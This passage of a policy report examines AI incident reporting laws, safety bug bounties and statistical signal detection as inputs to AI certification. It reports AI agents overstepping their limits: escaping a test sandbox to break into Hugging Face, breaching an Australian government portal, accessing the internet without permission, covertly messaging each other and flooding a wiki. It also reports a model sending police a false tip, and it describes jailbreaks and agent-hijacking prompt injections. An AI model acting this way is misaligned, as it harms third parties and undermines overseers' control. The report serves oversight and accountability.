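The American vaccine reporting system meets all three. When reports of a reaction rise above the normal level, as reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) did after COVID-19 vaccination, health agencies investigate that combination of vaccine and reaction and inform those concerned. Dai and colleagues imagine ChatGPT users sending in transcripts with comments. If the transcripts showed widespread dangerous flattery, OpenAI would restore the previous version and examine why its own tests had missed the problem.

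They know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that does all this. The incident databases are not tied to one system. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws, collect individual reports but usually resolve them one at a time. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping Claude conversations by topic, covers one company's models but draws on conversations in general, not on cases that a user flagged as a problem.

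Existing certificates are furthest from meeting the requirement to act on reports. AIUC-1's requirements, for example, do not specify how many complaints, or what kind, should reopen a certificate. An administrator that decides this in advance will find it harder to explain away an inconvenient pattern of complaints later.

The choice of administrator also matters a lot. A provider has the logs but also a commercial interest in the product. A deployer sees only its own customers, and a charity or public agency is independent but has to ask for the logs. Dai and colleagues do not discuss certification, but a certification body could plausibly take on the job, since a certificate's scope already defines the system the reports would cover. It would have to guard against false reports from competitors and remember that the people who complain are not a random sample of those harmed.

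### The legal duties

Regulators are the one channel where keeping quiet can be unlawful. The duties below apply to different companies and mostly to grave events.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Not yet applicable |
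| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act are mainly AI in regulated products (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). Article 72 requires providers of these systems to plan and carry out post-market monitoring, and Article 73 requires them to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach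 of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so for them Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains that a provider that does not yet have all the facts should send an incomplete report to meet the deadline. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that might affect a later search for the cause. Software updates and changes to log files can count as alterations. The rule is awkward for AI because the natural response to a dangerous failure is to patch the model within hours, but it is a good rule because the patch may replace the only version on which anyone could reproduce the failure. A provider that notifies the authorities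 quickly and saves a copy can still patch the model the same day.

The draft is less convincing on fundamental rights. To limit the number of minor cases authorities receive, it makes a breach reportable only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes applicants because of their ethnicity. But each applicant sees only their own rejection, so unless somebody collects and compares complaints, the provider may never learn that it has anything to report. The deployer is better placed to notice, but according to AI CERTs, a training company, deployers have to report only if the provider stays silent.

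The European Commission originally gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. The EU Council approved a simplified set of rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says Article 73 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It still lists the guidance as a draft.

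Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

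In the United States, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, made the case for reporting adverse events on the ground that even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm. SB 53, which California passed later that year, is narrow by comparison. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

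- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test meant to provoke such deception

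Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed. New York adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with essentially the same definition and the same 72-hour deadline. It finds no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits.

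Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that laws like New York's select companies by the computing power and money behind a model. They argue that an agent's risk depends more on how much it may do unsupervised, where it works and which tools it has. They also point out that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download cannot see what happens to it afterwards, so the duty to report should extend to others in the supply chain.

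A certification body will therefore learn very little from reports made under these laws. A deleted customer database fits none of California's four categories, and an agent that invents refund rules is neither a high-risk system nor close to causing a serious incident. AIUC-1 tests for both kinds of failure. If the people who issue and rely on such a certificate want to hear of these failures, its terms will have to require reports of them.

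### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the OECD's entry on deleted files, also took part.

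California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. That is a natural reading of SB 53. Control over the models had clearly failed, but nobody was killed or injured. The item on deception requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is hard to establish afterwards. Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would probably have made no difference.

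OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers the break-in, since it caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably none of the other listed harms. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

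The notification led the AI Office to send OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, because it judged the material they had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which cover the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed in their risk assessment and security. A certification body would want to ask similar questions.

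The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since published a definition that fits the case far better. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The document's voluntary guidance advises developers to set severity scores, open channels for outsiders to report incidents, and notify the affected parties and the government.

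The definition of a control incident has one large gap for certification. When an agent obeys a prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense for studying models that exceed their instructions on their own. The distinction will matter less to a buyer whose agent has emailed the customer list to a stranger, and AIUC-1 certification covers resistance to such attacks.

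None of these documents would have required anyone to tell that buyer about the Hugging Face break-in. A company with a certified agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol learned of it when the public did. The company had good reason to want its agent retested, although the incident is weak evidence about the product because OpenAI's tests used reduced safeguards.

### Reports that developers publish themselves

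Much of what outsiders know about incidents of unsafe AI behaviour comes from the developers. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on which cases it will investigate and disclose. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

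Outside researchers prompted the framework by documenting, less than two weeks earlier, about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then promised the framework and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it had not told the EU's AI Office about the wiki either. The company also had not filed a formal report on an episode involving RubyGems, a public software registry, where independent researchers alleged that its agents had looked for a security hole to exploit. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv suggests that the company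 may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

Voluntary reports can be very good. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is more detailed than anything the law requires, and the company also let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. But developers decide which events to write up, and the wiki came to light only because strangers went through the edit history of a defunct website. A developer may have published few incidents because its model behaves well or because it chose not to disclose others.

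### Occurrence, detection and notification

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer detects an incident can leave out much of the delay. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

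Almost all of that delay came before detection. The deadlines in California and the EU start when the company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so a company can take two months to notice, report within a fortnight and still comply fully. The fault in the earlier example, which occurs 100 times a day, would cause about 6,000 failures in two months unnoticed, and 1,500 more if the company used all of a 15-day deadline. Better monitoring could prevent most of the 6,000, while cutting the deadline to 72 hours would at best prevent most of the 1,500, and only if somebody acts on the report.

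Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company went public on 21 July. Two days from detection to disclosure is fast, but the agents had already been active for more than a week.

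Sometimes the delay is in notification. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The EU's provision for incomplete first reports would address this. A certificate could include the same provision and also require the holder to record all three dates, so that the certification body can see whether the problem is monitoring or candour.

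### Near misses and protection for candid reports

GovAI recommends that governments make near misses reportable, along with events during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so they reveal a weakness sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

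OpenAI's history is a strong argument for a duty to report to a regulator. In late May 2026 one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents accessing the internet without permission. In early July heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. The company closed one security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, but the leaders who handled the outage did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen in May. Days later the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems. A duty to report might have made somebody write down the May events and ask whether they had stopped, though it would not have fixed poor communication within the company.

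Reporting is hardest on small deployers, which have no compliance department, and on honest companies, whose records look worse than their rivals'. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they ask for shared infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. Including near misses would also greatly increase the number of reports. If companies had to file a separate report each time an AI invented a refund rule, regulators would have too little time for serious incidents such as deleted databases. Filing one report per fault, with a running count of occurrences, would avoid most of this problem. So would limiting the duty to near misses that could have led to serious harm, though companies would have to judge which ones qualify and would be tempted to judge leniently.

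Legal protection is more contentious. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. A company's lawyers will therefore want the report short and vague. The Commission has given an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it can still be used against the company. GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, which shield companies from some legal consequences if they report early and openly.

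Critics can reply that AI companies already face little liability. Fischer and Presta note that American hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. If the victim of a break-in also can't use the company's report in court, they may be left with no evidence and nobody to hold responsible.

A narrower safe harbour would address part of this objection. It could keep the report out of court but leave the logs and the underlying facts available to victims. Companies that hid an incident or left a known fault unrepaired could be excluded. It is uncertain how much more candid companies would become, because a lawyer who fears the logs will still advise against drawing attention to them.

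## Bug bounties and the disclosure of flaws

Bug bounties attract people who look for failures on purpose, while most complaints and incident reports come from people who ran into a failure by chance. Participants send in flaw reports, which show how somebody could make a system behave unsafely, whether or not the flaw has harmed anyone yet.

Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws, but AI developers were slow to extend the practice to unsafe behaviour. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report safety problems through a separate form because investigating them took so much specialist work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that there was still no technology company with a formal process for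 paying people who found safety flaws in its chatbot's output. Several companies now have such a process.

### How a bounty works

Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden on a web page can make a company's shopping agent send a customer's address to a stranger. She first checks the scope of the company's bug bounty, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. She must also accept its rules of access. Anthropic, for example, requires participants in its security bounty to create their accounts with special email addresses, which helps its staff investigate and confirm their reports. She then submits her findings, usually through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which run bounties for other companies.

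The company's staff try to reproduce the problem. Under Anthropic's rules, a report earns nothing if it has too little detail for staff to do this. If they succeed, they rate the flaw's severity, pay a reward based largely on that rating, and pass the report to the engineers who will fix it. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration shows engineers when an attacker could exploit the flaw and with what effect. After the fix, the researcher may publish her findings if the company's terms allow it.

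### How unsafe behaviour differs from a software bug

An ordinary bug usually appears every time someone repeats the steps that cause it, but a language model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. For its public safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high. Arithmetic supports the objection, since an attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100).

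OpenAI has a practical reason for the threshold, since its staff would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that flaw even once. But software can often make that many attempts overnight. A better rule would require researchers to report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and would base the reward on the success rate and the possible harm.

Engineers also generally agree that a program should not crash or reveal passwords, whereas a model's correct behaviour is often a matter of opinion. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had invented. The invented cases could fall within the model's known error rate, or they could come from a deeper fault that the developer ought to disclose. Nobody can tell which without a statement of how the model is supposed to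 perform.

The same flaw may also affect models from several developers. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who finds such a flaw has to identify and notify each company herself, and if she stops after the first, the others may never hear of it.

### What the developers pay for

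Many of the largest rewards are for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden topics.

| Programme | Open to | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | The public | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
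| OpenAI, biology | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | A universal jailbreak for a set of biology questions | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology | Approved or invited researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement | A universal jailbreak for a set of biology questions | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | The public | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | $20,000 |
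| Gray Swan contest, autumn 2026 | The public | Prompt injections that hijack agents | $300,000, shared |

The forum essay gives the figures for Anthropic and Google, and Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the $7,500 figure. In July, OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the Gray Swan prize money.

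OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw, $172,000 with bonuses, is 23 times its top reward in the public safety bounty. A security flaw can expose every customer's data at once, so some difference is reasonable. But researchers who earn their living from bounties will spend their time on security flaws, because the rewards are larger.

None of these programmes is designed to find an airline agent that invents refund rules. Google excludes hallucinations. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its list, but only if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy. Requiring a remedy is unfortunate for certification, because a certification body most urgently needs to hear about the flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

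Published results are limited. In Anthropic's first bounty for jailbreaks, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, only detailed answers to all ten counted as success. The result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but a certification body would also want to know whether anyone extracted some of the answers, since even nine out of ten would have counted as a failure.

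OpenAI's safety bounty had paid out for six flaws when the forum essay appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. Since $250 is the minimum, every payment in those months must have been $250. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

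### The DEF CON exercise

A better-documented attempt took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. Staff of the institute and of UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

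To win, participants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately written claims into the card that no model could meet. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, while a second model, WildGuard, filtered out harmful uses. Judges assessed whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the card.

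The judges wanted proof of a systematic failure, and a single bad answer rarely met this standard. They most often rejected reports that gave only one example of a known kind of failure. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, which stopped participants from submitting only the attempts in which the model had failed. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

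The judges' workload nearly became unmanageable. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges began with quick checks and returned most reports at that stage. To encourage frustrated participants, they introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, and the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

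One security engineer objected first to the high standard and then to the end of the small rewards. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. Organisers who want rigorous reports may therefore have to pay for a limited number of weak ones while people learn.

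The judges also needed knowledge that AI researchers often lack. They had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance and whether an answer that is taboo in one culture was harmful in another. They could consult legal experts, but they suspect they managed partly because the participants were all hackers with similar interests. Clinicians would need to judge reports about a hospital's agent.

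While processing the reports, the judges discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they had intended, which made the combined system easier to jailbreak. Participants could not see this setting. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation has to describe the whole system and not just the model. A certificate's scope should also cover the whole system.

One policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. Its model card could be read as supporting that use. The organisers accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice, which did not make OLMo itself any safer. A certificate holder could likewise respond to a flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope. This is honest if buyers are told and the deployer blocks the excluded use. Otherwise, the holder has changed the certificate's wording without addressing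 the dangerous behaviour.

Even so, the DEF CON rule suits certification well. A certificate consists of claims, and a flaw report that contradicts one of them is evidence that the certificate is wrong. This works only if the claims are specific enough to be shown false. Suppose the certified claim is that an agent refuses at least 99% of requests for unauthorised refunds. A tester who makes 200 representative requests should then obtain, on average, at most two refunds. If she obtains ten, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because an agent that met it would grant ten or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. A claim that the agent is "safe" could not be tested this way, because it doesn't specify how many refunds would be too many.

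Later public contests have mostly tested whether people can break a model's safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, opened its online Arena a month after DEF CON. Its chief executive told Kahn that skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacks on agents require more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to test them. A clean result from a public contest in 2026 may therefore reflect a better model, a smaller pool of capable attackers, or both.

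### How severe is a flaw?

Software companies have a common scale for the severity of a security flaw. AI developers had no equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way to make Anthropic's new Fable 5 model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5.
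- **12 June:** the US government, which had learned of Amazon's report, imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.
- **The following weeks:** Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.
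- **30 June:** the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

This case comes close to the full process that certification needs: a report, a suspension, a fix, an outside test and reinstatement, all within three weeks of the suspension. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a flaw had to be to justify taking a model offline. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed far out of line with those findings. Anthropic had reason to play down the flaw and had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, though outsiders can check the comparison with other models. The fix also added a filter that blocks harmless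 requests more often.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than existing tools do, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use and is easier to discover. If it gives them nothing new, it scores 0 whatever its other features.

A certification body should not adopt this scale unchanged, though it is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. If a certificate states that an agent refuses a certain kind of request, and a jailbreak makes it comply, the statement is false even if every rival model would have complied too. The scale also measures what an attacker gains, so it does not cover an agent that deletes its own customer's files.

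### Standard reports, shared disclosure and legal protection

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A year later Longpre and colleagues published FLARE-AI, a working version of the form and the shared system. To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

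Existing forms have between seven and 53 fields. Most identify the model only by name, although developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need its version and how the reporter accessed it. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, so the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

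The researcher can then send one report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. A description of an unrepaired flaw could leak from one of them, but FLARE-AI reduces this risk by keeping no central copy and letting the researcher choose the recipients. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Certification bodies are not among the listed kinds of recipient, but the design makes new ones easy to add. A body that has certified six agents built on the same model could then have all six tested after a single report, whereas at present it would depend on six companies to tell it about the flaw.

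Legal protection matters because testing whether an agent refuses dangerous requests means making dangerous requests, which a provider's terms of use may forbid. American hacking law requires intent, which is easy to prove against a researcher who deliberately gets past a safeguard. Whether she has gained unauthorised access is less clear, and a careful researcher may decide not to take the risk. She often cannot protect herself by staying anonymous either, since only three of the 12 systems allow it.

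Bug bounties usually offer some legal protection to researchers who follow their rules. McGregor and colleagues want the same protection for independent testing of systems that have no formal programme. The main objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. The protection can exclude most such cases by requiring researchers to report promptly, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and harm no one else. A harder problem is that a provider can only promise not to take legal action itself. Someone who tests an airline's agent may need that promise from both the airline and the company that supplied the model, and neither can bind a prosecutor. A certification body could at least require the promise from every certificate holder.

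### Too many submissions

Paying for reports also attracts bad ones, and AI has made them almost effortless to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a stream of plausible but worthless machine-written reports. If a check takes half an hour and one report in five is genuine, reviewers spend two and a half hours for each real flaw they find. If the share falls to one in 50, they spend 25 hours, and the genuine reports wait longer in the queue.

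AI developers can automate part of the checking. OpenAI's engineers already use models to reproduce software vulnerabilities, and a company could similarly replay a reported prompt a hundred times before anyone reads the reporter's argument. Replaying a prompt shows whether the behaviour is real, though not whether it matters, and helps to establish which model produced it. SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs reports that when a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic concluded that some of his examples had not come from Fable 5.

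Bugcrowd filters submissions by the submitter's record, and McGregor and colleagues recommend such a system. It would save a lot of time, but it would also turn away newcomers, some of whom are very good. The most successful participant in Gray Swan's original Arena, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. A company could let unknown researchers submit one or two reports at a time and raise the limit as they prove reliable.

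### What a certification body should require

A certification body should give no credit for the existence of a bounty. Anthropic lists its bounty, alongside filters and monitoring, among the measures by which it meets its own safety standard, but a company can run a bounty with a tiny reward, a narrow scope and no publicity, and then report truthfully that nobody has found anything. The certification body should ask how many people took part, what they were allowed to test, how many reports they submitted and how the company dealt with each one.

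The certification body should also receive the rejected reports, because a company may reject a flaw as outside the bounty's scope even though it contradicts a claim in the certificate. The confidentiality agreements in the biology bounties are defensible, since nobody benefits from publishing a working jailbreak for dangerous biology, but they should let both the company and the researcher inform the certification body. AIUC's insurance business gives companies that fear higher premiums a reason to keep their bounties small. Withholding the findings from the people who set the premiums would remove some of that pressure, but it would also make the premiums less accurate.

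Fixes need a time limit. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but an agent with 10 million conversations a day would hold 900 million in that time. A certification body could set one deadline of a few days to contain a serious flaw, for instance by disconnecting the agent from the payment system, and another of several weeks to repair it. If the certificate holder misses the first deadline, the body should act without waiting for the second.

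## Telling a real pattern from noise in reports

A count of reports gives no failure rate without the number of uses, a problem drug regulators share with AI incident databases. Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* that nobody knows how many patients took a given drug. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports.

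### The proportional reporting ratio

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one of the standard measures of disproportionality on the British database of suspected drug reactions. It needs only four counts. For an AI model they could be:

| | Reports that the model encouraged self-harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 |
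| Other versions | *c* = 60 | *d* = 5,940 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the harm's share of the reports on the new version, divided by its share of the reports on the others:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

In this example, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4% divided by 1%, or 4.0. Under the usual rule, an analyst looks further if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if the version made no difference, and it exceeds 4 by chance in about one test in 22. Here it is about 55, so the new version easily meets all three conditions.

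The 95% interval for the PRR comes from its logarithm:

ln PRR ± 1.96 × √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)]

The square root is about 0.20, which gives an interval of 2.7 to 5.9. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

The calculation doesn't include how often people used either version, so it can't show that the new version is four times as dangerous. The next table adds three ways that a total of 500 million conversations could be divided between the two versions. The reports and the PRR are the same as above in each case.

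| Conversations on the new version | Conversations on other versions | Self-harm reports per million, new version | Self-harm reports per million, other versions | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 450 million | 0.80 | 0.13 | 6.0 |
| 200 million | 300 million | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 300 million | 200 million | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

In the middle row, the new version produces self-harm reports at the same rate as the others. Its PRR is high because its users complain much less about everything else, so an improvement triggered the alert. The PRR can also miss a real problem, which is worse. If a new version failed ten times as often in every category, each category would keep its usual share of the reports and every PRR would be 1.

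*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review, criticizes the many published studies that use such ratios to claim that a drug caused a side effect, estimate how common a side effect is or rank drugs by safety. None of these uses is legitimate, but a high PRR is a reason to read the individual reports.

The interval doesn't account for bias either. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the new version and self-harm, and 40 more users of that version report old conversations of that kind. The model is unchanged, but *a* is now 80 out of 1,040 reports, and the PRR rises to about 7.7, with an interval of 5.5 to 10.7. The lower end has doubled, so the evidence looks stronger. Publicity that made users report every kind of problem twice as often would leave the PRR unchanged, because 80 out of 2,000 is still 4%.

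### Where to set the threshold

Evans and his co-authors tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 alerts in three years. On closer examination, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illness rather than the drug, and 17%, about 82 alerts, needed further evaluation. That is a respectable yield for a method that needs only four counts. However, these were the new drugs with the most reports, and the rule would have much less data for a product with few reports.

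AI has a close equivalent of the illness problem. If a mental-health service is the first to adopt a new version, reports about self-harm will be common among that version's reports even if it behaves well. Comparing versions within the same service corrects for this. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours this kind of subgroup analysis in large databases, where the method found more true drug reactions with fewer false alarms. In a small database, the subgroups may contain too few cases to be useful.

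According to the same guideline, the choice of threshold affects the results more than the choice of statistic. A low threshold gives reviewers too many false alarms, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real problems. The European Medicines Agency has tested a rule that requires three reports and a lower 95% bound above 1, with no minimum PRR. This rule can catch a modest increase in a common harm, which a minimum PRR of 2 would exclude. To reduce false alarms, the guideline recommends raising the minimum number of reports before raising the minimum ratio.

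Screening many harms produces some alerts by chance. If an analyst checks 200 categories in which nothing has changed, about five will show an increase with a chi-squared above 4. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan's database, keeps the three customary conditions and adds a fourth to limit the share of alerts that are false. A certification body should do the same. It should also test its rule on past reports about faults it understands, because no threshold carries over reliably from one database to another.

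### When there are only a few reports

One report where an analyst expected 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, and so do 100 reports where she expected ten. The second is far better evidence. Bayesian shrinkage builds this difference into the estimate by starting from the assumption that the product and the harm are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed number, *O*, and the expected number, *E*:

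shrunken ratio = (*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½)

The single report now gives 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, while the 100 reports give 100.5/10.5 = 9.6. In the self-harm example, 100 of all 7,000 reports concern self-harm, so the expected number on the new version is 1,000 × 100/7,000 = 14.3. The ordinary ratio is 40/14.3 = 2.8 and the shrunken one is 2.7, because shrinkage has little effect on a count as large as 40. Both are below the PRR of 4.0 because the expected number includes the new version's own reports. Analysts often take the logarithm of the shrunken ratio to base 2, call the result the information component, and raise an alert if the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero.

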